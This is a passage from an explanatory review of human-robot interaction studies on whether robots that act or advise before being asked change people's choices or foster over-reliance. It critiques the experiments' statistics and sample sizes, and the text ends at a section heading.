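# How robots that help before being asked affect human decisions, and the risk of over-reliance

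## What anticipatory assistance is and why robots do it

Anticipatory assistance is help that a robot begins, based on a prediction, before a person has asked for it or announced a choice. For example, a robot barista making smoothies might track a customer's eyes as they look over the ingredients, then start reaching for the one it rates most likely. If the prediction is right, the drink is ready sooner. In *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, Newman, Biswas and colleagues ask what happens when the robot predicts artificial banana flavouring but the customer is leaning towards a real banana. The customer can correct the robot or settle for the flavouring, but either way they decide while the arm is already moving, so their final choice may not be the one they would have made alone.

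A wrong smoothie matters little, but developers also want robots to do laundry, tidy up and prepare meals in people's homes, where they would make such guesses all day. Patel and Chernova (2026) explain in *Robots That Take Initiative* that such a robot should not simply wait for orders, because giving instructions is work and people in user studies preferred a robot that learns their habits to one they must constantly instruct. The other reason for robots to act before being asked is speed, which the early experiments set out to improve.

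### Reactive, anticipatory and proactive robots

A reactive robot acts only on a request or on what the person is already doing, while a proactive robot takes the initiative. Anticipatory assistance is one way of taking the initiative, and researchers disagree about whether "proactive" means anything more than "anticipatory". In *Anticipation and Proactivity*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu complain that the literature uses the two words interchangeably, and propose definitions based on what the robot does with its prediction. By their definitions, an anticipatory robot accepts the action it predicts and prepares for it, while a proactive robot does not accept that action and prompts the person to do something better or safer.

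In their experiment, a person carries an object towards a robot about five metres away, with obstacles in between and at least four possible routes. The reactive robot heads for where the person's hand is now, and the anticipatory robot heads for where it predicts the hand will be in 2.5 seconds. The proactive robot uses the same prediction, but if the person has taken a needlessly long route, it mentions the shorter one and asks which they prefer. *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) keeps these three types of robot, but its proactive robot hints instead of asking. It drives partly towards the goal that suits the robot better, so that the person may notice and change course.

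Other authors use "proactive" more broadly. *Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022), a review of over 200 papers on assistive robots, counts any robot that acts before an explicit command as proactive. Patel and Chernova find researchers applying the label to everything from timing a movement to asking questions, and sort the field into three formal levels instead. The robot barista is proactive in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, because nobody built it to change the order. This distinction matters because studies of robots designed to steer people can show that steering is possible, but not whether robots designed only to save time steer people by accident.

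### How a robot predicts intent

Intent prediction means estimating a person's goal or coming choice from signals such as gaze, movement or past routine. Gaze is useful because the eyes run ahead of the hands. According to *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy*, people handling objects look at the object of interest before the corresponding movement begins. (Shared autonomy is control that blends the person's command, from a joystick for instance, with the robot's own command into one movement.)

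Huang, Andrist and colleagues, in *Using Gaze Patterns to Predict Task Intent in Collaboration*, used this regularity to predict requests. They recorded 276 episodes in which one person asked another for sandwich ingredients, and trained a classifier on four features of the asker's gaze: the number of glances at each item, the length of the first glance, the total length of all glances, and which item the person looked at last. On the recordings, the classifier predicted the right ingredient 76% of the time, about 1.8 seconds before the person spoke.

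Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, then connected the classifier to a robot arm that serves smoothies. Eye-tracking glasses record where the customer is looking about 30 times a second, and software identifies the menu item there. The classifier predicts the next ingredient and gives the prediction a confidence score. A single reading is unreliable, so the robot pools the latest 15 predictions, about half a second's worth, and cuts a prediction's weight by a quarter for each step back. Once the pooled confidence reaches 0.36, the robot plans a movement. At 0.43 it carries out part of the plan, and the arm moves closer to the ingredient when confidence is higher. The robot does not grasp the ingredient until the customer has spoken, which makes a wrong guess easier to undo.

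Predictions from body movement cover a similar time span. In Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu's handover experiment, a camera in the robot's head tracks the person's body, a neural network forecasts the next 2.5 seconds of movement, and the robot plans a path to the forecast position. It repeats this cycle as the person walks.

Robots can act much further ahead by learning a person's routine. Patel and Chernova describe methods by which a robot observes a household over time, learns what the person tends to do next, and does it first, minutes or even hours early. This lets the robot anticipate a coffee at eight in the morning, with cream and sugar, which it could not do if it inferred goals only from what the person was doing at the moment. The robot also acts earlier in the decision. The gaze-reading arm moves while someone is choosing, whereas a coffee already on the counter at eight may arrive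 before the person has considered whether to have one.

### The experiments that began it

Hoffman and Breazeal (2007), in *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, started from a contrast. Two people who repeat a job together come to mesh their actions smoothly, while people and robots tend to work stop-and-go, each waiting for the other. They built a simulated factory in which a person brings the parts of a cart to a workbench and a robot fetches the right tool to join them. The anticipatory robot keeps a tally. If n(x|j) is the number of times that tool x came next after the bench was in state j, the robot estimates the probability of needing x as roughly

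p(x|j) = n(x|j) / Σₖ n(k|j),

with a small correction for tools that have not yet come up. It then compares expected times. Fetching a tool early saves waiting if the guess is right and costs an extra trip if it is wrong. Waiting avoids the mistake but costs h, the time until the person's next move.

How soon the robot acts without being asked therefore depends on h, which the designer sets. When h was 250 simulation frames (a little over eight seconds) and a simulated partner always brought the same part next, fetching the welder early became the better choice on the fifth repetition. When h was 100, this took until the sixteenth repetition, and when h was 500, the robot acted on the first. When the partner brought one part 70% of the time and another 30%, the robot waited for 12 rounds.

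Thirty-two people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then built ten carts each, some with the anticipatory robot and some with a reactive one. Among the 27 whose data Hoffman and Breazeal could use, best times were significantly shorter with the anticipatory robot, but mean times were not, at the usual 95% level. The participants' impressions differed more clearly. On a seven-point scale, they rated the anticipatory robot 5.7 for its contribution to the fluency of the work, against 4.1 for the reactive one, and 5.0 against 2.8 for seeming committed to the team's success.

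Hoffman and Breazeal attribute the weak result for mean time partly to several participants who noticed that the robot was changing its behaviour. These participants began to vary the order in which they brought the parts to find out how the robot worked, which slowed its learning. Their reaction is also an early sign that people respond to being predicted, although the study did not measure how much.

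*Effects of anticipatory perceptual simulation on practiced human-robot tasks* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2010) reports a follow-up with a physical robot, which gave a firmer result. The robot was a desk lamp that had to shine the right colour on the right spot as a person worked through a repeated sequence of eight steps. The study kept 33 participants. Those with complete records needed 1,196 seconds in total with the anticipatory lamp and 1,402 with the reactive one, or about 15% less time with the anticipatory lamp. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some people who worked with the anticipatory lamp wrote disparaging comments about themselves, such as "The robot is better than me" and "I am obsolete". Nobody in the reactive group wrote anything similar.

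Unlike those two tasks, Huang and Mutlu's left the person free to decide what the end result should be. They had 24 people order two smoothies, one from the gaze-reading robot and one from a reactive robot, choosing five fruits each time from a menu of 12. The gaze-reading robot grasped the requested fruit 6.3 seconds after the request on average, compared with 8.8 seconds for the reactive robot. It predicted 67 of 120 requests correctly, or 55.83%, while blind guessing would have been right between 8% and 13% of the time. Even after a wrong prediction it took 7.4 seconds, partly because about half of the wrong guesses were for a fruit next to the right one.

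These numbers are a good reason to move early when the aim is to save time, but they cannot show whether the robot influenced what customers ordered. Huang and Mutlu counted a prediction as correct when it matched what the customer then asked for, and the arm could already be moving by that point. If a customer had switched to the fruit the arm was approaching, Huang and Mutlu would have counted that as a correct prediction. There is no evidence that this happened often, but one participant said that the robot went for what their eyes were on "before I even made a decision". Eight participants volunteered that they preferred the anticipatory robot. Two preferred the reactive one, and one of these called the anticipatory robot's awareness "kind of freaky".

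### Four outcomes that are easily confused

A robot that helps before being asked could affect a person in at least four ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

In the barista example, the customer ends up with something other than what they would have picked if the arm had not moved. This is intent reshaping, a change in a person's goal or choice caused by the robot's actions. To detect it, researchers need to know what the person would have done without the robot, but they can't run the same moment twice. Asking people beforehand is risky because stating an intention may alter or fix it. Newman, Biswas and colleagues therefore inferred intentions from gaze, and compared groups of people who chose candy while the robot moved in different ways or kept still. The comparison is easier in simulation, provided the simulated person can react to the robot. Patel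 and Chernova call for closed-loop evaluation, which tests a robot with a person, or a model of one, who responds to what the robot does. A fixed recording of someone's behaviour would hide any influence because the person in it doesn't react to the robot.

A changed choice may do no harm, since the customer might have had no firm preference or might like the flavouring better. Over-reliance is accepting a robot's help or advice when it is wrong or does not fit what the person wants, so only trials with bad help can reveal it. Someone who accepts nine correct suggestions in a row may have checked all of them or none, and an observer cannot tell which until the robot makes a mistake. Trust ratings cannot replace such trials because they measure a person's attitude, not what the person does when the help is bad.

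The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events. It can weaken even when a person's choice stays the same, and it can stay intact when a robot changes the choice without the person noticing. It also doesn't always match how fast people work or which kind of help they prefer. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small experiment. Eighteen people built a tower of coloured bricks from memory, once alone, once with a robot that helped on request and once with a robot that brought bricks and pointed out errors unasked. It was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly operates a robot that participants believe is acting by itself. The operator sat in plain view, but participants thought the operator was only monitoring the robot. People were fastest alone, but two thirds preferred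 the robot that helped unasked. Agreement with the statement "I felt in control of the outcome" averaged 5.8 out of 7 alone, 6.2 with help on request and 6.0 with unasked help. With so few people and a single question about control, these differences mean little, but the 28% who preferred help on request said it was because they wanted more control.

Dependence is a lasting loss of the effort, skill or confidence to act without the robot, so a single session cannot show it. In the brick experiment, 88% of participants asked the on-request robot for bricks at least five times, while only one person asked the other robot for anything. The second robot had usually brought the brick already, so this difference does not show that people were becoming more passive. To find dependence, researchers would have to let people use a robot repeatedly, then take it away and compare how well they manage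 with how well people who never had it do. The self-deprecating remarks about the lamp show reduced confidence on the day, but the experiment did not test whether it lasted.

All four outcomes relate to personal autonomy, a person's ability to decide and act on reasons and values that are their own. Robot autonomy, by contrast, is how far a robot acts without human input. An arm that finds, grasps and pours an ingredient unaided after the customer has ordered it has considerable robot autonomy, but the customer still decides what to order. In their review of assistive robots, Newman and colleagues describe the ideal as a robot "autonomous in action but subordinate in goal". This is simplest when the person has a goal before the robot moves. Anticipatory assistance often starts while the person is still forming the goal, so the robot's movement can tip their decision even if the robot then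 serves the goal they choose.

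## Experiments in which the robot moves before the person chooses

The candy experiment by Newman and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a robot's early movement changes what people choose. It showed no statistically significant effect, but it was too small to rule out even a fairly large one. Two other teams have moved robots to change where a person goes. Both report that some people changed course, but neither shows how many would have done so anyway.

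### Choosing candy in front of a robot arm

In the candy experiment, each participant sat across a table from a robot arm, with three bins between them. The researchers revealed a different candy in each bin, gave the participant five seconds to decide, and then lit up the buttons for choosing. When the participant pressed a button, the arm fetched the matching bin and held it out, and the participant took a candy to keep.

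Everyone did this three times. The arm kept still until the button press in the first round, which was practice, and again in the second. For the third round, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups, with 33 people in each group in the final analysis. In the helpful group, the arm moved towards the candy that the software rated as the person's favourite, and the buttons lit up only when it had finished moving. In the contrary group, the arm moved towards the candy rated as the person's least favourite, as a robot might do by mistake. In the still group, it waited for the button press as before. (Newman and colleagues call the helpful movement "collaborative" and the contrary one "adversarial".)

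The ratings came from an eye tracker. The software sorted each reading into one of four areas, one for each bin and one for the robot. It ignored looks at the robot and kept a running count for each bin, giving recent looks more weight than old ones. It predicted that the bin with the highest count was the person's favourite and the one with the lowest was their least favourite. Unlike the classifier behind the smoothie robot, this method needed no training on earlier recordings.

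The researchers used six flavours of a candy brand that most participants did not know, so few could pick an old favourite. The candies were all the same shape and size, and their intricate labels and wrappers revealed little about the taste, so people had to look closely at each one. Before the third round, the researchers removed the two candies that the person had already picked, filled the bins from the remaining four and shuffled the positions. This stopped people from repeating an earlier choice. It probably also left many of them without a strong preference, since the candies they had liked best were gone.

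### The observer's paradox

Asking participants beforehand which candy they wanted could have made them stick to their answer, and would also have revealed that the researchers were interested in their choice. Measuring people's behaviour can change it, a problem known as the observer's paradox, and Newman and colleagues designed much of the experiment to avoid this.

The researchers relied on gaze because people look at things anyway. Eye-tracking glasses would have been more accurate, but people look at things differently when they are wearing a device that makes them feel watched. They instead adapted a small tracking bar made for computer screens, so the software could only identify which area a person was looking at.

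The researchers also advertised the study as a "handover game", so that participants would think about how the robot passed objects and not about their own decisions. Each person saw the early movement at most once, so it was new to them and they could not work out a pattern. Participants kept the candy, which gave them a reason to choose what they wanted, whereas an earlier experiment with obedient and rebellious robots had offered only virtual rewards. The researchers did not ask anyone to explain their choices, because asking early would have made people self-conscious in later rounds, and asking just after the arm had moved would have encouraged them to make up reasons. Participants could write optional comments at the end.

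These precautions make the choices more natural but limit what the experiment can prove. The experiment did not directly record what participants intended, so the analysis depends on how well their gaze reveals it. Each person contributed only one choice after the arm had moved, so each group's result is based on just 33 choices.

### How well gaze revealed the choice

In the second round, when the arm kept still for everyone, 44% of participants chose the candy the software had predicted as their favourite, compared with 33% expected by chance. The chosen candy was among the software's top two 80% of the time, compared with about 66% by chance. Both differences were statistically significant, so where people looked did help predict their choices, but the predicted favourite was still wrong more often than right. The software was more useful for identifying the candy a person did not want.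 After about three seconds, participants seemed to have ruled out one candy and were looking back and forth between the other two.

In the third round, the predictions for the still group were right only 33% of the time, no better than guessing. Newman and colleagues suspect that some people had stopped choosing by taste and were testing the robot. One participant had noticed that the arm seemed to have more trouble reaching the middle bin, and wrote, "I purposely chose a candy in each location to test that."

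After the experiment, the researchers trained a better classifier on the data, using much the same gaze features as the smoothie robot, but it helped only a little. It correctly predicted 54% of choices in the second round and 45% in the still group's third round. When they also gave it the gaze recorded after the buttons lit up, its accuracy reached about 90%, but only about 1.5 seconds before the person pressed a button. On average, people pressed a button 3.9 seconds after the buttons lit up, and by then the arm had finished moving.

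A robot that anticipates a person's choice saves more time by starting earlier, but it is also more likely to guess wrong. Gaze predicts the choice most reliably in the last second or two before the person makes it, when an early start saves little time.

### Did the arm change what people took?

People in the helpful group took the candy that the arm had moved towards significantly more often than people in the contrary group. The same gap would appear even if the arm had no influence, because it moved towards predicted favourites in the helpful group and predicted least favourites in the contrary group, and people take their favourites more often. The second round shows how large the gap would be without any movement: 44% took their predicted favourite, and about 20% took their predicted least favourite.

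The still group is a better comparison. In the helpful group, 42% of people (14 of 33) took their predicted favourite, compared with 33% (11 of 33) in the still group. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.612). People in the contrary group were also not significantly more likely than people in the still group to take their predicted least favourite (p = 0.751).

Even the nine-point gap may have nothing to do with the arm's influence. The helpful group chose the candies that the software ranked first, second and third 42%, 36% and 21% of the time. That is almost the same as the split among participants in the second round, before the arm ever moved early, which was about 44%, 36% and 20%. The gap appears only because the predictions were less accurate for the still group. In principle the still group is the fairer comparison, because its members were at the same stage of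 the experiment and were assigned at random. But some of them were testing the robot's reach. If seeing the arm move satisfied that curiosity, people in the helpful group may have gone back to choosing by taste, which would raise their figure even if nobody followed the arm.

Poor predictions could also have hidden an effect, because many people in the helpful group did not get a helpful movement. According to the better classifier, only 17 of the 33 saw the arm move towards their favourite, while seven saw it move towards their least favourite. Newman and colleagues re-sorted the participants using the new predictions, but this did not change the statistical results.

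Some of the printed statistics are wrong. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the observed counts are from what one would expect if the groups did not differ, and each value corresponds to a particular p-value. For comparisons of two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, the printed pairs do not match:

| Comparison | Printed chi-squared | Printed p | p that the printed chi-squared implies |
|---|---|---|---|
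| Helpful and contrary groups | 0.242 | 0.028 | 0.62 |
| Helpful and still groups | 1.47 | 0.612 | 0.23 |
| Contrary and still groups | 0.663 | 0.751 | 0.42 |

The test comparing the helpful and still groups can be repeated from their counts of 14 and 11. With the usual correction for small samples, chi-squared is 0.258 and p is 0.612, so the printed p-value is correct but the printed chi-squared is not. The other two tests can't be checked because the paper does not give the contrary group's counts. The researchers also report recruiting 118 people and excluding 21, which leaves 97, but they analyse 99. These errors do not make the comparisons with the still group evidence of influence, since neither difference is significant by either p-value.

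### How large an effect the experiment could have detected

A non-significant result does not mean that the arm had no effect. How much it tells us depends on the experiment's power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Newman and colleagues do not report a power calculation, but a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

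n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the proportion of people who would take their predicted favourite if the arm kept still, and p₂ is the proportion who would if the arm moved towards it. The factor 7.84 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% significance level.

With 33 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the arm doubled the share of people who took the favourite, from 33% to about 67%. To detect a rise from 33% to 42%, the researchers would have needed roughly 450 people per group. The 95% confidence interval for the observed difference runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 32, so the arm could have made people less likely to take the favourite, had no effect, or swayed almost a third of them.

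The comparison could also miss an influence if the arm drew some people towards a candy and put others off it, because the two reactions would cancel out in the group's total. The comments suggest that people reacted in both ways.

### Signs that people reconsidered

Of the 66 people who saw the arm move early, 58 mentioned the movement when the researchers asked what had been different about the last round. The other eight had noticed nothing or only minor differences, such as the change of candy.

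One participant felt that the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, and said this led them to pick a different bin from the one they had originally wanted. It is unclear whether they switched to the middle bin or away from it. Another wrote that the robot's decision "definitely influenced my decision", but added that they would have taken that candy anyway. A third saw the arm stop in front of the candy they wanted and briefly considered taking another, but kept to their choice because they thought it would make the robot's job easier, "even though it's a robot". A fourth also thought about saving the robot work, but disliked the colour of the wrapper and chose a different candy.

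These comments are the experiment's best evidence that a robot's early movement can be a factor in someone's decision. They also reveal a motive unrelated to taste, the wish to spare the robot effort. But commenting was optional, so nobody can tell how common such thoughts were. People can also be wrong about what influenced them, and anyone the arm influenced without their noticing would not have reported it.

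For each moment after the buttons lit up, Newman and colleagues calculated how often people looked at the candy they went on to take, a measure that does not depend on what people noticed. In the still group, this frequency rose steadily until the button press. In the contrary group, it fell sharply after the arm moved and recovered only towards the end. The researchers think the movement made people start deciding again.

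That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that people were looking at the arm. It had stopped by the time the buttons lit up, so they were not following its movement, but it may still have been hovering near the least favourite candy, and the software could have counted a look at the arm as a look at the bin. The researchers do not report a statistical test of the difference between the groups, and they show this analysis only for the contrary and still groups, so it does not cover a robot that guesses correctly. Even if people in the contrary group did reconsider, their final choices gave no clear sign that they changed their minds.

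### Robots that move in order to change a person's course

Bo and colleagues set out to influence people, and their results look much stronger. In a set-up much like that of Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, thirty people walked towards one of four goals while a robot approached. Each person did this 12 times, four times each with the reactive, anticipatory and proactive robots. The proactive robot hinted at a better goal by aiming for a point between the goal closest to itself and the one that the person seemed to be heading for:

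robot's target = γ × (goal closest to the robot) + (1 − γ) × (person's predicted goal)

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. When it is near 0, the robot goes where it expects the person to go, and when it is near 1, the robot heads for its own preferred goal. To set γ, the software measures how well each route lines up with the straight line between the person and the robot. If A is this alignment for the person's route and B is the alignment for the robot's, then

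γ = 1 / (1 + e^(−B/A − 1)).

As printed, this formula strongly favours the robot's goal. If the two routes line up equally well (A = B), γ is 0.88. If the person keeps to a route that the robot rates as worse, the robot slows down and asks which goal they prefer.

To see whether the hints worked, the researchers grouped the paths that people walked with the proactive robot by shape. They report that in 54% of trials, people started towards an outer goal and then switched, without being asked, to an inner goal closer to the robot. In 30%, the robot gave way and met the person at the predicted goal, and in the remaining 16%, it had to ask. One participant first thought that the robot was going to the wrong place, but then "realized it was guiding me by its movements".

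The 54% is hard to interpret. Bo and colleagues describe it as a share of the trials that went to the two inner goals, but the other two figures include trials in which the person may have ended up elsewhere, so it is unclear which trials they counted. More importantly, they give no switching rate for the reactive or anticipatory robot. People chose their own way around the obstacles, so some may have curved towards an inner goal whatever the robot did. The researchers recorded everyone's path with all three robots, so the same analysis should be possible for the other two. That analysis would also show whether a robot that only anticipates, without trying to steer, changes where people go.

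In the questionnaires, people said that the proactive robot influenced their decisions significantly more than either of the other robots did. This suggests that the anticipatory robot felt less like an influence than the proactive one, although people can only report influence they noticed.

When people switched, they were giving up a goal that the researchers had assigned, and each goal came up once per robot. An assigned goal is easier to give up than something one wants, particularly when the robot seems to have found a better place to meet. Trials with the proactive robot also took 8.3 seconds longer on average, although people rated its speed as no less appropriate than that of the other robots.

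Durdu, Erkmen and Erkmen had tried to redirect people years earlier, in *Estimating and reshaping human intention via human–robot interaction* (2016). They built a room with a worktable, a bookshelf, a coffee machine and two robots, a chair and a small set of stairs, both on wheels. Cameras tracked where the person was and which way they were facing. From this, a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring something unseen from a sequence of observations, estimated whether the person intended to get a book, rest at the worktable, get coffee or explore the robots. The researchers compared the model's estimate when a robot started to move with its estimate after the robot had moved.

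In one case, a participant was busy at the worktable when the stairs in front of the bookshelf began to move. The person tried to work out what was happening, then got up and went to get a book, as the researchers had wanted. Other participants went for coffee, looked at the robots or did not react.

Newman and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that robots reshaped the intentions of 68% of its 15 participants. That cannot be a count of people, because 68% of 15 is 10.2. The text of the 2016 paper does not contain the figure, but the overall result is a graph of how successful the reshaping was over the course of the experiment, so the 68% may be a reading or an average from that graph. *Morphing Estimated Human Intention via Human-Robot Interactions*, an earlier report by Durdu, Erkmen and Erkmen (2011) with Alper Yilmaz, describes 15 students in the same room and does not give the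 percentage either. The two papers probably draw on the same recordings, since each includes a set of posture measurements with the same digits.

It is unclear what the 68% refers to, and the experiment had no comparison group. People left alone in a room with books and coffee will get up from the table sooner or later. They may also get up because a rolling staircase surprises them, without taking its movement as a suggestion. The researchers attribute the effect to the attention that the robots' first movements attracted, and most participants no longer changed their plans easily once they understood the robots. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* mentions similar fading with one type of robot designed to get people to give way. Participants in that 2025 study insisted on going first more often once they knew the robot. If novelty explains much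 of the effect, experiments that show people a movement only once, as the candy experiment did, may overstate how much a familiar robot at home would influence them.

### Why close decisions should be easiest to sway

Some decisions should be easier to influence than others, according to a standard model of how people choose. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, use it to explain how the timing and physical effort of a choice can affect its outcome. In this model, called the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options gathers evidence for one or the other until the total reaches a threshold, and then they choose. If x is the balance of evidence so far, it changes at each step according to

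x(t + 1) = x(t) + A + W.

A is the steady pull of the better option, and W is random noise. The balance starts at zero if the person has no initial leaning. It might trigger one choice when it reaches +1 and the other when it reaches −1. When A is large, the balance moves quickly to one side and the noise has little effect. When A is close to zero, the balance wanders, and which side it is on at any moment is largely a matter of chance. Demanding an answer while it is wandering can therefore affect the outcome.

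Falandays and colleagues give the example of a woman who has given up veal for moral reasons but still finds it tempting. She looks back and forth between the veal and the chicken on a menu. If the waiter asks for her order while she is looking at the veal, she may order it, though a second or two later she might have chosen the chicken.

In one experiment, psychologists asked people moral questions, such as whether murder is ever justifiable, and showed two possible answers on a screen. A computer picked one answer at random as the target. Once the person had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, the computer prompted them to decide. People chose the target 58% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the timing made no difference. The figure fell to 54% when the researchers included trials in which the person never looked at both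 answers for long enough. In a follow-up using moral questions on which people were about evenly divided, it was 52%. The timing had no effect on another set of questions, on which people probably had clearer preferences.

A simulation by Falandays and colleagues produced the same pattern, using a version of the model in which people give less weight to the option they are not looking at. Across 50,000 simulated decisions for each case, the simulated people chose the target 56% of the time when the options had equal value and 52% when one was much better than the other.

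None of these experiments involved a robot, but the model could apply to one. A robot that reads gaze tends to move when the person is leaning towards an option. If they take its movement as a cue to decide, it prompts them to decide while they are still leaning that way, as the waiter did. The movement may also draw their eyes to one option and so give it more weight. In the candy experiment, the timing should have mattered less, because people could take as long as they liked after the buttons lit up. But the candies were unfamiliar and the person's earlier picks were gone, so many of the choices were probably close.

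An arm that has already moved towards one option may also make the other options slower to get. This might influence more than just close decisions. Falandays and colleagues had 80 students answer 72 questions each with a computer mouse, and secretly slowed the cursor to 45% of its normal sideways speed whenever it moved away from a randomly chosen answer. Students picked that answer 51.4% of the time, and none reported noticing that the cursor was slower in one direction. The effect was no weaker for questions on which people probably had clearer preferences. But it was only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not know how strongly each student felt about each question. A robot that has already made coffee creates a similar imbalance, since accepting the coffee takes less effort than asking for tea.

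Effects this small would be difficult to detect with a robot. If an arm raised the share of people taking a candy from 33% to 35%, and each person chose only once, researchers would need about 8,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Eighty students were enough for the mouse experiment because each made dozens of choices. Newman and colleagues could not have each person make that many choices without giving participants time to work out what the arm was doing, which they were trying to avoid.

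If the arm moved towards a randomly chosen bin and the movement had no effect, about a third of people would still take that candy, whatever their preferences. A consistently higher share would show that the movement itself attracts choices, and the researchers would not have to infer anyone's intention from gaze. However, the experiment would not reproduce how a real assistant moves towards what a person already seems to favour.

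Even if robots sway mainly close decisions, their influence can matter. A person torn between two candies loses almost nothing by getting either. But the woman in the restaurant had already decided which dish she wanted to be eating, so she would lose more by getting the other, even though both tempted her about equally at that moment.

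## Experiments in which the robot speaks up before it is asked

A robot that speaks can name an option outright, so its influence is easier to notice and refuse than that of a robot arm whose movements people have to interpret. Most of the robots in the following experiments were designed to give advice, so any influence they had was intended.

### A shoe-shop assistant with three levels of initiative

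In *Design and Evaluation of Service Robot's Proactivity in Decision-Making Support Process*, Peng, Kwon and colleagues (2019) had 36 students shop for shoes with help from Pepper, a humanoid robot. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and each student tried all three levels of proactivity.

At the lowest level, the robot waits for the customer to ask for help. At the middle level, it guesses what the customer needs and recommends shoes only after the customer confirms the guess. At the highest level, it recommends shoes without checking its guess. If a customer lingers by the running shoes, for example, the robot stays quiet at the lowest level, asks whether they want running shoes at the middle level, and suggests a pair at the highest.

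The reactive robot left students with more control but made less use of its abilities. Students considered the most proactive robot inappropriate, although it gave them plenty of information. The checking robot narrowed the options while keeping students involved in the choice.

The students also rated how much they depended on the robot's recommendations, and the checking robot scored highest, ahead of the most forward one. This may be because recommendations fit better when the robot has checked what the customer wants. People may also take advice more seriously from a salesperson who has consulted them than from a pushy one.

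A self-rating like this measures how much people think they used the advice, and the most proactive robot may have swayed the students more than they noticed. The rating can't show whether they would have bought different shoes without the advice or would have rejected a bad recommendation. Because it comes from a single session, it also can't show lasting dependence.

### Advice before or after the person decides

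In *Effects of a Social Robot's Autonomy and Group Orientation on Human Decision-Making*, Rau, Li and Liu (2013) measured a robot's influence by counting changed decisions instead of asking for ratings, and found that the more forward robot had more influence. They told 48 students in Beijing to imagine that their yacht had caught fire in the middle of the Atlantic. The students had to make ten decisions, including which supplies to take to the life raft and what to do about a shark. They first made the decisions alone, then went through them again with a robot.

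Half the students had a reactive robot. When the shark appeared, the student chose between keeping quiet and sounding an alarm. The robot then said the alarm might be better, and the student could switch or stay with their choice. The other half had a proactive robot, which recommended the alarm as soon as the two options appeared. The student could only accept or reject the recommendation.

A robot can apparently influence people's decisions more without gaining more of their trust. Students changed an average of 5.40 decisions to match the proactive robot's advice, compared with 4.88 for the reactive robot (p < 0.001). They tended to trust the proactive robot less, rating it 4.19 out of 7 against 4.61, but this difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.084).

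The averages need some caution because they cannot come from simple counts of decisions. Whole numbers that average 5.40 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.49, but the reported figure is 0.46. Rau and colleagues may have adjusted the averages for differences between the students, but they do not explain how. Either way, the extra influence amounts to about half a decision in ten.

It is not evidence of over-reliance either, because following the robot's advice more often would usually have improved the students' decisions. Rau and colleagues programmed the robot to give very accurate advice, although they introduced it as an ordinary student with six months' sailing experience.

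Early advice may have more influence, one reason being anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever starting point one is given. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

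A recommendation could act as a starting point in a similar way. In terms of the drift-diffusion model, advice would move the starting balance from zero to x₀, closer to the threshold for the recommended option. If the two options are equally good, the chance of ending up with the recommended one is then roughly

(1 + x₀) / 2.

A starting balance of 0.2 would raise that chance from 50% to 60%. This effect is smaller when one option is clearly better. Advice that comes after the decision is less likely to change it, because the balance has already reached a threshold and the person would have to reconsider.

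But the shipwreck experiment does not isolate this effect. All the students had already chosen once before they met the robot, so neither group heard the advice first. The robots also differed in more than timing. Students had to reverse a choice they had just made for the second time to follow the reactive robot, but only had to click to accept the proactive robot's advice. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same buttons, change only when the robot speaks, and add a third group without a robot to see what people choose on their own.

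### One recommendation or a full list

In a Japanese shopping mall, a robot's recommendation seemed to have a strong effect when it was the only offer, but had almost none when people had seen the alternatives. In *Recommendation effects of a social robot for advertisement-use context*, Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues (2013) placed a 30-centimetre robot beside a large screen, where it gave directions and printed coupons. A human operator handled the speech recognition.

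The researchers compared three scripts. In one, the robot showed visitors all the coupons for restaurants or shops and let them choose. In another, it offered only one coupon, for a Korean restaurant in the daytime or the food court in the evening. In the third, it showed the full list and then offered to recommend one.

| Script | Visitors who talked to the robot | Printed any coupon | Printed the coupon the researchers were promoting |
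|---|---|---|---|
| Full list only | 138 | 16 | 1 |
| Recommendation only | 118 | 10 | 10 |
| Full list, then recommendation | 104 | 19 | 1 |

Shiomi and colleagues conclude that a robot should make a single recommendation if the aim is to promote a particular shop. But visitors who heard only the recommendation could not print any other coupon, and 28 of the 38 who considered the coupon turned it down. The third script better tests whether the advice steered people, and only one of the 19 coupons printed under it was the promoted one. Adding a recommendation may have encouraged people to print something, but there is no sign that it directed them to the robot's choice.

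This could be because people saw the full list before they heard the advice, which made anchoring less likely. Shiomi and colleagues did not try the reverse order. They also ran each script on a different weekday instead of assigning visitors at random, so the crowds may have differed.

In an earlier trial in the same mall, almost nobody printed a coupon after a robot started the conversation. The robot spoke first if a visitor stood within three metres of it for more than three seconds without greeting it. With the small robot, 14 of the 70 people who started the conversation themselves printed a coupon, compared with none of the 25 whom the robot addressed first. With a 1.2-metre robot, the figures were 7 of 91 and 1 of 63, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who greet a robot are probably more interested in it to begin with, so these figures do not prove that speaking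 first puts people off.

### A household robot that notifies, suggests or steps in

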